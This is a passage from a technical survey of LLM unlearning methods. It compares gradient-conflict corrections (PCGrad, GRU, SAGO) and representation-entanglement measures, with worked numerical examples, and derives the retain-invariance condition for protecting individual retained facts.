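which lies between −1 and 1. It has the same sign as the dot product but carries no information about size. With gradients of length 2 and 3, a cosine of −0.5 and $\eta=0.01$, the retain loss rises by 0.03. If the forget gradient is ten times as long, the rise is 0.3 at the same cosine.

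Whether a positive or negative dot product between the forget and retain gradients is bad depends on how a paper defines its losses. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) uses the ordinary next-token loss for both sets. With a positive dot product, a step that makes the retain text more likely also makes the forget text more likely, so positive is the bad case.

When the losses are written so that lower is better, the measured cosines are usually negative. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine of −0.40 over 100 steps of gradient difference on the WMDP computer-security task. That is a strong conflict, since two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions would almost always have a cosine within 0.0001 of zero. *AIM* (2026) reports a weaker conflict, with a cosine of about −0.12, at the first step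 of unlearning in a model that handles both images and text.

### The G-effect

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, turned the dot product into a score for unlearning objectives, the gradient effect or G-effect. At step $t$ it is

$$e^{(t)}=\nabla_\theta R(D;\theta^{(t)})\cdot\nabla_\theta L_u(D_u;\theta^{(t)}),$$

where $L_u$ is the objective under study, $D_u$ is the forget data, and $R$ measures the model's error on some data $D$, by default with the next-token loss. On the forget data, the score should be strongly negative, because lowering the objective should raise the error there. On all other data, it should be zero or positive.

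The derivation adds up many small updates. If the model barely changes, every gradient stays close to its starting value, and the total change in error is roughly a negative constant times the first dot product. Real unlearning changes the model too much for this approximation to hold, so the score must be recomputed at each step. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that they simplify the effect of curvature (how fast the gradients change).

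They computed the score for several objectives on TOFU while training Llama-2-7B for about 60 steps to forget 5% of the benchmark's authors. Under gradient ascent, the scores on forget and retained data fell together to around −350,000, mostly between steps 20 and 40. They fell so far because the gradient of $\log p$ is $\nabla p/p$, which divides by a very small number once a token is forgotten. By about step 30, $1/p$ had passed $10^{17}$ for tokens that the model had already forgotten, so even a slight conflict caused enormous damage. Their remedy, weighted gradient ascent, multiplies each token's term by $p^\alpha$, which cancels the $1/p$ exactly when $\alpha=1$.

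NPO's scores were only in the tens for $\beta=1$, and forgetting outweighed the damage. It gave more weight to examples that did little harm to retained data, but many of those also contributed little to forgetting. RMU did about as much harm as good and was very sensitive to the choice of layer. Training the model on replacement answers worked only in the early steps, after which the score indicated relearning. Without a retain loss, every forget loss harmed retained data.

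The scores match the models' later behavior fairly well. With an added penalty for changing the model's predictions on retain data, weighted gradient ascent cut extraction strength on the forget set from 0.77 to 0.01, while training on replacement answers raised it to 0.84. But weighted gradient ascent also cut extraction strength on retained data from 0.83 to 0.47, even though TOFU's model utility, which averages over broader material, rose slightly in the same run.

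### How PCGrad, GRU and SAGO change the update

The G-effect diagnoses a conflict, and three related methods use the same dot product to correct it. The oldest, PCGrad ("projecting conflicting gradients"), has nothing to do with forgetting. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, designed it for training one model on several tasks at once. For each pair of tasks, PCGrad computes the cosine of the two gradients over all the parameters that the tasks share. If the cosine is negative, it removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

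$$g_i\leftarrow g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\,g_j .$$

With more than two tasks, it repeats this in random order and then combines the results.

Yu and colleagues expected a negative cosine to cause trouble only when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the curvature is high. Otherwise, they did not consider it harmful, since the sum of the gradients still points downhill for the total loss. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) added that PCGrad works well only if the order of the tasks is random, which suggests that removing the "conflicting" part of a gradient may not always be correct.

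*GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to unlearning. Its method, gradient rectified unlearning (GRU), finds the vector closest to $g_f$ whose dot product with the retain gradient $g_r$ is not negative. If there is no conflict, that vector is $g_f$ itself. Otherwise it is $g_f$ with its component along $g_r$ removed, as in the formula above. GRU treats all the model's parameters as one long vector. Since the gradient of a small retain batch is noisy, GRU detects and removes conflicts using a moving average of recent retain gradients. If the resulting vector exceeds a set length, GRU shortens it. GRU uses the retain gradient only as a constraint and does not add it to the update.

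Xiao and colleagues treat keeping knowledge as the main task and forgetting as a secondary one. Their version of PCGrad therefore changes only the forget gradient, then adds the retain gradient to it. It does this separately for each module, a part of the network with its own parameters, so it can correct conflicts that a test on the whole gradient would miss. If the dot product of the two gradients is −3 in one module and 5 in another, the total is 2 and GRU makes no correction, while the modular version corrects the forget gradient in the first module.

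Sign-align gradient optimization (SAGO) chooses between the retain and forget gradients separately for each parameter. If the two gradient components for a parameter have opposite signs, SAGO uses only the retain component. If the signs agree or either component is zero, it uses only the forget component.

A two-parameter example shows the differences. Let $g_r=(1,1)$ and $g_f=(1,-5)$ in a single module, with a step size of 0.01. The changes in loss are first-order approximations.

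| Method | Update direction | Change in retain loss | Change in forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gradient alone | (1, −5) | +0.04 | −0.26 |
| Gradient difference | (2, −4) | +0.02 | −0.22 |
| GRU | (3, −3) | 0 | −0.18 |
| PCGrad plus retain gradient | (4, −2) | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| SAGO | (1, 1) | −0.02 | +0.04 |

Protecting the retain loss slows progress on the forget loss, and in this example SAGO's step even undoes some forgetting. That reversal is not typical of a real model, where many parameters have gradients of the same sign. Over the 100 steps that Xiao and colleagues tracked, SAGO's update had an average cosine of 0.17 with the forget gradient, compared with 0.29 for PCGrad and 0.50 for gradient difference.

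### What the two-task paper proves and measures

Xiao and colleagues prove that the final update of both methods has a non-negative cosine with the retain gradient. For PCGrad with equal weights, the corrected forget gradient $\tilde g_f$ is orthogonal to $g_r$ whenever there was a conflict. The dot product of the final update with $g_r$ is then just $\lVert g_r\rVert^2$, and the cosine is

$$\left(1+\frac{\lVert\tilde g_f\rVert^2}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

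For SAGO, each parameter contributes either $(g_r^i)^2$ or a product of two numbers with the same sign, so no term in the sum is negative.

They also claim that SAGO's update is always closer to the retain gradient than PCGrad's, which is false in general. With retain gradient $g_r=(1,1)$ and forget gradient $g_f=(0.1,-0.2)$, PCGrad's update is $(1.15,0.85)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.989 with $g_r$, while SAGO's is $(0.1,1)$, with a similarity of 0.774. In their experiment, SAGO's average similarity was higher than PCGrad's, at 0.57 compared with 0.52. Plain gradient difference averaged 0.42, so an update can align well with the retain gradient on average without any correction.

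On WMDP, the corrections made a large difference. The table gives accuracy on the hazardous biology questions, which should be low, followed by accuracy on MMLU, which should be high. The original Zephyr-7B model scored 64.4% on the biology questions and 59.8% on MMLU, and guessing gives 25% on both. Every run added a retain loss on Wikitext.

| Forget loss | Plain weighted sum | PCGrad | SAGO |
|---|---|---|---|
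| Gradient ascent | 24.7 / 25.1 | 24.5 / 53.0 | 26.0 / 54.1 |
| NPO | 30.5 / 38.2 | 32.9 / 55.4 | 30.0 / 56.0 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 / 26.7 | 28.7 / 56.4 | 28.2 / 57.4 |

With gradient ascent or SimNPO, the plain sum left the model hardly better than guessing on MMLU, and the corrections restored most of its ability. This supports gradient similarity as a signal, because the retain gradients came from Wikipedia text, while the test was an academic exam. PCGrad accounts for most of the gain, and SAGO adds about one point. Applying the correction module by module also helped a little. With gradient ascent, PCGrad applied to the whole vector reached 51.0% on MMLU, two points below the modular version.

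The comparison with rival methods is less convincing. Xiao and colleagues list RMU at 50.1% on MMLU, but Li and colleagues, who developed RMU, reported 57.0% on the same model in 2024, with 29.3% on the biology questions, which is about as good as SAGO. Xiao and colleagues list GRU at 42.1%, while the GRU paper reports 50.3% with the same combination of losses.

Performance also seems to drop more on knowledge closer to the target. The RWKU benchmark tests whether a model that has forgotten certain famous people still knows facts closely related to them. Xiao and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3-8B, which scored 85.1 on the related facts before unlearning. SAGO's best result was 56.9, compared with 53.5 for PCGrad and 44.9 for the plain sum. Llama-3-8B therefore kept only 67% of its score with SAGO, while Zephyr-7B kept 96% of its MMLU score in SAGO's best biology run. The models and tasks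 differ, so distance from the target may not explain the whole gap.

### Retain gradients that cancel

All these methods compute $g_r$ by averaging over a batch of retain examples, and an average can hide damage to individual examples. Suppose the forget gradient is $(1,0)$ and the retain set has two questions, with gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. One question might be about Challenger's first flight and the other about Sally Ride.

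The mean retain gradient is $(0,0)$, so its dot product with the forget gradient is zero, and so is the G-effect on the retain set. GRU, PCGrad and SAGO detect no conflict and leave the forget gradient unchanged. A step of size 0.1 then moves the parameters by $(-0.1,0)$, which lowers the loss on the first question by 0.1 and raises the loss on the second by 0.1. The model gets worse at answering the second question, about Sally Ride, but the average retain loss doesn't change.

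Larger batches don't solve this, because they only estimate the same average more accurately. GRU's moving average has the same weakness. With very small batches, the outcome depends on which questions are in the batch. If PCGrad tested for conflict using only the Sally Ride question, it would find a complete conflict and remove the entire forget gradient.

Exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but the average can hide damage even without it. Suppose a step lowers the loss on 999 retain questions by 0.001 each and raises it on one question by 0.5. The average falls, so the dot product is positive, even though the model may have lost a fact completely.

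Unlearning tends to damage some retain examples more than others. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves that, for gradient ascent in linear regression, the difference from a retrained model is concentrated on examples aligned with the deleted one. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found a similar pattern in a language model, where a subset of the retain examples accounted for most of the degradation. To protect each fact, a developer would have to check the gradient of every retain example separately.

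### What the signal can certify

If the dot product of an update with $g_r$ is not negative, a small enough plain gradient step does not increase, to first order, the average loss on the examples used to compute $g_r$. This criterion is precise, but it is only a signal when used to predict what will happen to individual facts, to other texts, or over a whole training run.

Even the average retain loss can rise when a step has a realistic size. Suppose the retain loss along one parameter is $50x^2$ and the model is at the minimum, $x=0$. The gradient is zero, so it doesn't conflict with any forget gradient, but a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. Curvature accounts for more of the change in loss when a model has already learned the retain set well, because its retain gradients are small. GRU's theorem on retention accounts for curvature but guarantees only that a corrected step leaves the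 retain loss no higher than an uncorrected one would. It also requires the curvature along the forget gradient to be a large share of its upper bound, 84% when the cosine is −0.4.

The optimizer can also break the guarantee. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales each component of the update by its recent size. GRU's update in the table above, $(3,-3)$, is orthogonal to $(1,1)$, but if AdamW halves the first component, the dot product becomes −1.5 and the step raises the retain loss. Rescaling affects SAGO less because it doesn't change signs. But AdamW also mixes in earlier updates, which may have the wrong sign for the current retain gradient.

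The certificate also covers only the retain examples, but unlearning can damage the model's predictions even on subjects unrelated to the forgotten text. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) used gradient ascent without a retain loss to remove sets of 50 Wikipedia passages from Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original value on the forgotten passages, 3.8 times on other passages about the same subject, and 2.4 times on unrelated subjects.

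Unlearning can badly damage a model even when GRU checks every step for conflict with the retain gradient. Wang, Wang and colleagues combined GRU with gradient ascent on two benchmarks. On TOFU, with 5% of the authors to forget, adding GRU raised model utility from zero to 0.52, compared with 0.63 before unlearning. On WMDP, the combination left MMLU accuracy at 28.5%, down from 58.1%.

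## Representation similarity as a signal

Gradient similarity depends on the forget loss and changes at every step, whereas a developer can compare hidden representations once, before choosing a method. Researchers expect forgetting to do more damage where the forget and retain representations overlap. They call this overlap entanglement, but use the word for several different measurements.

### From hidden states to a score

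Each layer of a language model produces one vector per token, so a question of 12 tokens has 12 vectors at the final layer. To compare whole examples, researchers usually average these vectors and scale the result to length 1. If $h_t(x)$ is the final-layer vector at position $t$ of a text with $T$ tokens, the vector for the text is

$$\phi(x)=\frac{\bar h(x)}{\lVert\bar h(x)\rVert},\qquad \bar h(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t(x).$$

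The forget set and the retain set then become two clouds of points. The averaging weights every token equally, so in "Sally Ride flew on Challenger in 1983" the vector at "1983" gets no more weight than the vector at "on".

The variance-based entanglement score is a common way to compare the clouds. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, adapted it from earlier work on learned representations:

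$$\text{ES}=\frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_R\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j\in F}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_F\rVert^2}{\frac12\left(\lVert\mu_R-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_F-\mu\rVert^2\right)}.$$

Here $R$ and $F$ are the retain and forget sets, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_F$ are their mean vectors, and $\mu$ is the mean of all the vectors. The numerator measures the spread within the two sets, and the denominator grows with the distance between their means, so a higher score means more entanglement.

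Suppose each vector is a single number, with retain examples at 0 and 2 and forget examples at 4 and 6. The retain mean is 1, the forget mean is 5, and the overall mean is 3. The numerator is 1 + 1 = 2, the denominator is ½(4 + 4) = 4, and the score is 0.5. If the forget examples move to 2 and 4, the distance between the retain and forget means halves. The numerator stays at 2 but the denominator falls to 1, so the score quadruples to 2.

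The score depends only on means, spreads and set sizes. Suppose half the retain examples are at −3 and half at 3, while half the forget examples are at −1 and half at 1. Both means are zero, so the score is infinite, even though a simple rule (forget anything within 2 of zero) sorts every example correctly. Set sizes matter because $\mu$ lies closer to the larger set. With the same means and spreads, the score is 39% lower when the retain set is nine times as large as the forget set than when the sets are equal in size, so scores from different data sets are hard to compare.

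Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the whole clouds. It uses a kernel, a function that is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones, such as $k(u,v)=\exp(-\lVert u-v\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. Its square is

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[k(r,r')]+\mathbb E[k(f,f')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(r,f)],$$

where $r,r'$ are random retain vectors and $f,f'$ are random forget vectors. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. In the example with equal means, it is about 0.93 for $\sigma=1$, so it detects the separation that the variance-based score missed.

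The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to form the other. In one dimension, this means sorting both sets, pairing them by rank and averaging the squared differences. In the same example, −3 is paired with −1 and 3 with 1, which gives 4. For longer vectors, the method projects both clouds onto many random directions and averages the one-dimensional results. For both this distance and MMD, a higher value means less entanglement.

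### Changing what to forget

Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers. They sorted the training images by how far their vectors were from the overall mean, then took three blocks of 3,000 consecutive images from different parts of the list as forget sets. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the sets had variance-based scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612.

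They measured success by how closely the unlearned model's accuracy matched that of the retrained reference:

$$(1-d_F)(1-d_R)(1-d_T),$$

where $d_F$, $d_R$ and $d_T$ are the absolute differences in accuracy on the forget, retain and test images. All the unlearning algorithms did worse on the forget set with the highest entanglement score. Methods that train the model on wrong labels for the forget images suffered most. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a forget image and a retain image have similar vectors, teaching the model a wrong label for one also teaches it that label for the other.

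This result is only indirect evidence about collateral damage. A method that is 20 points off on either the forget images or the retain images, and perfect elsewhere, scores 0.8, so the score doesn't show which set the error is in. Choosing a different block of images also changes what the model has to forget, and images far from the mean may differ from the others in ways besides their overlap with the retain set.

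### Changing the model

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt ran a cleaner test in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026), keeping the forget set fixed and changing the model. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the tokens, were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an "adjacent" set used only for testing, and all other articles were the retain set.

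To control how far the models separated biology from everything else, they used selective gradient masking. In each of the 16 layers, they reserved a small group of parameters for biology: one of the 32 attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units that process each token. The procedure then treats training texts in three ways:

- For a biology article, it sets the gradient to zero for every parameter outside the reserved group, so only that group learns from the article.
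- For a random tenth of the other articles, it switches the reserved group off while the model makes its predictions, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
- The remaining articles train the whole model normally.

Shilov and colleagues developed this procedure in 2025 to remove knowledge by switching off the reserved group after training. Wybitul and colleagues left the group in place and used the procedure only to change the models' representations. They trained each model normally, then applied masking during the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the steps.

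They then compared final-layer vectors from 1,024 test examples. On all three measures above, more masking moved biology further from the other subjects. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the models fall into two groups more than along an even scale. The distance between the retain and adjacent sets served as a control, since masking treated both sets alike. That distance also grew, but a quarter to a third as much. Wybitul and colleagues suspect it grew because medical and chemistry articles contain unlabelled biology, which masking also moved towards the reserved group.

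Next, they applied three unlearning methods to each model without using any information about the reserved parameters. The first, weighted gradient ascent, includes a retain loss. The second, weight divergence regularization (WDR), trains on retain text while moving the parameters away from their original values, and its loss contains no forget text. The third, RMU, disturbs the hidden representations of forget text. They ran four to six settings of each method with five random seeds, and compared how much the retain loss had risen once the forget loss had risen by 0.4. A rise of 0.4 means the model gives the correct next token in forget text about two thirds of its former probability, as a geometric average.

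With weighted gradient ascent, the retain loss rose about four times as much in the model without masking as in the most separated models, and the results fell into the same two groups as the representations. With WDR, the ratio was only 1.3, and the standard errors overlapped. With RMU, the ratio was again about four, but the retain losses were about a hundredth of the size of WDR's, and the model with 20% masking did about as well as the well-separated ones.

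On the adjacent articles, which no method trained on, weighted gradient ascent again did about four times less damage in the separated models. WDR also did less damage in the separated models, but the error ranges overlapped. RMU showed no clear ordering.

Since the data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models, neither can explain the differences. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, because masking may also have changed other properties of the models. One likely candidate is where the knowledge is stored. Masking confines what a model learns from biology articles to a small group of parameters, which could reduce the damage from unlearning even if the final-layer vectors had stayed the same. The averages also cover whole subjects, so they can hide the loss of individual facts.

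### Pushing forget representations away

If separation reduces damage, an unlearning method could create it in a finished model. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, propose a term called CLReg that a developer adds to an existing forget loss and retain loss. For each forget question, it compares the question's vector $z_i$ with the vector $z_i^+$ of a paraphrase and with the vectors $r_j$ of retain examples. One version of the loss is

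$$L_{\text{CL}}=2\tau\,\operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\,\log\left(1+e^{-m_{ij}/\tau}\right),\qquad m_{ij}=s(z_i,z_i^+)-s(z_i,r_j).$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity, so $m_{ij}$ measures how much closer a forget question is to its paraphrase than to a retain example. The mean covers every pair of forget and retain examples in the batch, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the loss levels off. The loss is low when every forget question is closer to its own paraphrase than to any retain example.

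For one forget vector and one retain vector, gradient descent moves the forget vector by a positive multiple of $z_i^+-r_j$, towards the paraphrase and away from the retain example. The multiple contains the factor $1/(1+e^{m_{ij}/\tau})$. With $\tau=0.1$, this factor is 0.27 when the forget vector's similarity is 0.9 to the paraphrase and 0.8 to the retain example. If the similarity to the retain example drops to 0.2, the factor falls below 0.001 and the pair hardly affects training.

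Tang and Khanna prove that such a step lowers the dot product of the forget and retain vectors. With several retain examples, the proof requires an extra condition, which held for 94% of the 17,728 updates they logged. The proof assumes that the step changes the forget vector directly and leaves the retain vectors fixed. In a real model, the same parameters produce both, so an update can change the retain vectors too. Tang and Khanna present the analysis as motivation and rely on experiments for their claims.

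The table shows values from some of these experiments before and after adding CLReg. The forget score is 1 when the measures of forgetting match or exceed those of the retrained reference. The last column is model utility for TOFU and word overlap with the correct answers to retain questions for MUSE. Tang and Khanna omit the factor ½ from the variance-based score, which halves its values.

| Task and base method | Entanglement score | Forget score | Retained knowledge |
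|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU (Llama-3-8B), NPO | 22.3 → 17.3 | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.667 → 0.685 |
| TOFU (Llama-3-8B), SimNPO | 20.2 → 5.9 | 0.91 → 0.97 | 0.673 → 0.698 |
| MUSE books, NPO | 0.36 → 0.28 | 0.37 → 0.41 | 0.523 → 0.533 |
| MUSE books, SimNPO | 0.039 → 0.021 | 0.94 → 1.00 | 0.609 → 0.599 |
| MUSE news, SimNPO | 92.2 → 11.1 | 0.45 → 0.88 | 0.478 → 0.424 |

On TOFU, entanglement fell and the model kept more. On the news articles, the entanglement score fell the most, by 88%, but the retained score also fell, by 11%. SimNPO by itself had forgotten little of the news, so the retained score may have fallen because the model forgot more. Unlike Wybitul and colleagues, Tang and Khanna did not compare models at an equal level of forgetting.

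They also tested whether separation helps by itself or only because it adds another training signal. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for five epochs with CLReg and the retain loss but no forget loss, then for ten more with ordinary SimNPO. The combined score for forgetting and retention was 0.771, compared with 0.734 for 15 epochs of SimNPO alone. With NPO, the scores were 0.704 and 0.654. However, the first five epochs had cut extraction strength on the forget set from 0.89 to 0.43. CLReg had already caused much of the forgetting, so the experiment doesn't show that separation by itself makes later forgetting easier.

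The strongest evidence that CLReg protects retained knowledge comes from repeated unlearning requests. After four successive removals of news articles, the model had lost 37.1% of the knowledge it was meant to keep with SimNPO, compared with 3.0% with CLReg. However, the model with CLReg also forgot less of the targeted articles with each later request, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

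### Similar wording and similar topics

Separating biology from everything else divides the data by topic. Benchmark designers also tend to go by topic when they look for collateral damage, testing questions about related people or subjects. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, found more damage in questions worded like the forgotten material than in questions on related topics.

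They removed facts about ten public figures from Llama-3-8B, and about some of TOFU's invented authors from Llama-2-7B. In their example, the forget set contains "When was J. K. Rowling born?" They tested three kinds of retain question. The first covers facts about people in the same profession, such as the river on which Mark Twain piloted steamboats. The second covers facts about people linked to the target, such as Emma Watson's first leading role. The third has the same form as the forget question, as in "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

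To measure similarity of form, they replaced names, dates and organisations with placeholders and counted the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one question into the other:

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer question}}.$$

After masking, the Rowling and Mandela questions are identical and score 1. "When was X born?" and "Where was X born?" differ by two characters out of 17 and score 0.88, although one answer is a date and the other is a place.

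Chang and Lee adjusted four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, to reach similar levels of forgetting. Performance fell most on questions with the same form as the target under every method, and the drop was largest when they also shared its topic. Performance fell about equally on questions about the same profession and questions about linked people.

Training on questions of the same form also protected performance on those questions best. Compared with the other two retain sets, it reduced the performance drop on them by an average of 14.7 percentage points with an ordinary retain loss, and by 7.35 points with a penalty for changing the model's predictions. On the other kinds of question, it worked about as well as retain sets chosen by topic, and sometimes better.

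Chang and Lee attribute the damage to syntax, but their measure may also reflect meaning. Masking a name leaves the word "born" in place, so the Rowling and Mandela questions share a sentence pattern and ask for the same kind of fact. When Chang and Lee paraphrased the questions in another test, performance still fell more on those that had originally shared the forget set's form. If sentence structure alone caused the damage, rewording should have reduced this gap. The model may instead have become worse at giving dates of birth in general.

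Chang and Lee compared texts rather than hidden states, so their result doesn't refute the scores above. A model's vectors for the Rowling and Mandela questions may well be close together. But their result means that a developer who picks retain questions by topic can miss the ones most at risk. In the Challenger case, "What part failed on Apollo 13?" may need protection more than a question about Challenger's first flight.

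### The same score before and after unlearning

A measure of entanglement can also predict opposite outcomes for different unlearning methods. Shah and Le (2025) studied this in *The Limits of Obliviate* for facts a model is supposed to forget. They built a graph of people, places, objects and events, linked by how often texts mention them together. A prompt gets a high entanglement score if the things it mentions have strong, short connections in this graph. The score depends on the texts and the prompt, and doesn't use hidden states.

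In a 2026 revision of the paper, they tested facts about Harry Potter and United States senators on four models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. Before unlearning, prompts with higher scores produced more correct facts, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The correlations weakened to between 0.16 and 0.33 after unlearning with Eldan and Russinovich's 2023 method, which trains the model to give generic answers in place of specific ones. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on other text, the correlations turned negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, at −0.14 to −0.25.

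Shah and Le suggest that the generic-answer method only hides the model's connections, so a well-connected prompt can still bring back the fact. Gradient ascent seems to disrupt the connections themselves and does the most damage where they are dense. After gradient ascent, prompts with high scores also led to more invented answers.

The negative correlations are weak, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. They also concern only under-forgetting, because Shah and Le tested recall of the target facts and not of retained ones. Still, a prompt's score is the same whichever unlearning method the developer uses, but whether it correlates positively or negatively with recall depends on the method. A developer who calibrated the score on one method would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

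### From distance to damage

For a single layer, the relationship between representations and damage is exact to first order. Suppose a layer multiplies its input vector $h$ by a matrix $W$. The gradient of a loss with respect to $W$ is $\delta h^\top$, where $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. For one forget token and one retain token, the dot product of the two gradients is

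$$(\delta_f h_f^\top)\cdot(\delta_r h_r^\top)=(\delta_f\cdot\delta_r)\,(h_f\cdot h_r).$$

When a small gradient step on $W$ lowers the forget loss, its effect on the retain loss depends on both the similarity of the representations, $h_f\cdot h_r$, and the factor $\delta_f\cdot\delta_r$. If the similarity is zero, the retain loss does not change. If it is large and positive, the step lowers the retain loss when $\delta_f\cdot\delta_r$ is positive, raises it when $\delta_f\cdot\delta_r$ is negative, and leaves it unchanged when $\delta_f\cdot\delta_r$ is zero. A comparison of representations leaves out $\delta$, which depends on the loss. This is one reason the same distance between representations can lead to different damage under different methods.

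Forget and retain vectors can be far apart and still have a nonzero dot product $h_f\cdot h_r$. Suppose every retain vector is $(1,0)$ and every forget vector is $(0.5,0.87)$. Neither set varies, so the variance-based entanglement score is zero, its best possible value. But the dot product is 0.5, so a step on the layer's weights $W$ that uses only the forget gradient changes the layer's output for the retain examples by half as much as for the forget examples. For real texts, the full dot product sums over every pair of tokens at every layer, while the usual scores use one average vector per text from a single layer.

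The distance between representations helps predict average damage when the data, the method and the amount of forgetting are fixed, as in the experiment by Wybitul and colleagues, but it cannot guarantee that a particular fact will survive.

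## The condition for leaving the retain loss unchanged

A guarantee about a particular fact has to start from the loss on that fact. In geometric-disentanglement unlearning (GU), Zhou and colleagues replace the loose aim of "no side effects" with retain invariance, which requires that an update not change the loss on any retain example to first order. They then derive which updates meet this condition.

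### The proof

Let the retain examples have losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ and gradients $g_1,\dots,g_n$. An update $\Delta$ to the parameters changes each loss by

$$\ell_i(\theta+\Delta)-\ell_i(\theta)=g_i\cdot\Delta+\text{terms of order }\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 .$$

Retain invariance therefore means $g_i\cdot\Delta=0$ for every $i$. The retain-gradient subspace $T$ consists of all linear combinations $c_1g_1+\dots+c_ng_n$. GU's central result is that an update is retain-invariant if and only if it is orthogonal to $T$, meaning its dot product with every vector in $T$ is zero.

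Suppose first that $\Delta$ is orthogonal to $T$. Each $g_i$ is in $T$, since setting $c_i=1$ and the other coefficients to zero gives $g_i$. So $g_i\cdot\Delta=0$ for every $i$.

Now suppose that $g_i\cdot\Delta=0$ for every $i$, and take any vector $v=c_1g_1+\dots+c_ng_n$ in $T$. Then

$$v\cdot\Delta=c_1(g_1\cdot\Delta)+\dots+c_n(g_n\cdot\Delta)=0,$$

so $\Delta$ is orthogonal to $T$.

This elementary result reduces $n$ conditions to a single subspace, and an algorithm can remove the part of an update that lies in that subspace.

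*Go Beyond Your Means* (Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues, 2025) had already described the same condition as a surface, the set of all parameter settings that give every retain example exactly its original loss. If the model has $d$ parameters and the $n$ retain gradients are linearly independent everywhere on this set, this set is a smooth surface of dimension $d-n$. The directions along the surface at a given point are those orthogonal to all the retain gradients there. For a model with a billion parameters and 4,000 retain questions, the surface would still have 999,996,000 dimensions.

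### Why the average is not enough

Orthogonality to the average retain gradient requires only one equation to hold, while retain invariance requires as many independent equations as $T$ has dimensions. The difference matters even when the retain gradients don't cancel. Suppose the question about Challenger's first flight has gradient $(1,0,0)$, the question about Sally Ride has gradient $(1,1,0)$, and the forget gradient is $g_f=(3,-4,12)$. The average retain gradient is $(1,0.5,0)$. The table shows the first-order changes in loss for a step of $-0.01$ times each direction.

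| Direction | First flight | Sally Ride | Average of the two | Forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gradient, (3, −4, 12) | −0.030 | +0.010 | −0.010 | −1.69 |
| Made orthogonal to the average, (2.2, −4.4, 12) | −0.022 | +0.022 | 0 | −1.68 |
| Made orthogonal to both, (0, 0, 12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.44 |

GRU and PCGrad would leave the forget gradient unchanged because it does not conflict with the average gradient. Making it orthogonal to the average gradient more than doubles the damage to the Sally Ride question. Only the last direction protects both questions, but it reduces progress on the forget loss by about 15%. Shamsian and colleagues report that constraining each example separately also worked better than using the average gradient in their experiments on image classification and speech recognition.

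GU's formal proposition covers the total loss of every selection of retain examples. A selection can consist of one example, so this is the same as checking each example's loss. The paper's later argument that projection does not cancel forgetting is less careful. It requires only that the combined loss $L_r$ stay constant, but concludes that the update must be orthogonal to all of $T$. The second row of the table is a counterexample, since the combined loss stays constant there but the individual losses change.

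The same problem can occur within a single example. The loss on an answer is an average over its tokens, so an update can leave that loss unchanged while making "Sally" less probable and "1983" more probable. A developer who wants to rule this out has to treat each token as a separate retain example, which takes much more computation.

### GU's measure of entanglement

Any forget gradient splits into a part inside $T$ and a part orthogonal to it. Write $P$ for the projection onto $T$ and $P_\perp$ for the projection onto the orthogonal directions, so that

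$$g_f=Pg_f+P_\perp g_f .$$

GU measures entanglement by the length of the first part, $\lVert Pg_f\rVert$. Zhou and colleagues measure length with a matrix $H$, which we set to the identity for now. In the example above, $T$ is the plane of the first two parameters, so $Pg_f=(3,-4,0)$ and the entanglement is 5, while the whole gradient has length 13.

This measure has a direct connection to the retain loss, which the similarity of hidden representations lacks. It is zero exactly when a plain step on the forget loss is retain-invariant. It also limits the damage from a plain step of size $\eta$, because

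$$|g_i\cdot(-\eta g_f)|=\eta\,|g_i\cdot Pg_f|\le\eta\,\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert Pg_f\rVert .$$

For the Sally Ride question, the limit is about 0.071 at $\eta=0.01$, and the actual increase is 0.01.

However, the entanglement does not show whether a step raises or lowers the retain loss. If the forget gradient were $(3,4,12)$, the entanglement would still be 5, but a plain step would lower the loss on both retain questions. The entanglement also grows with the length of the forget gradient, so comparing two forget losses requires dividing it by $\lVert g_f\rVert$.

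### The steepest safe direction

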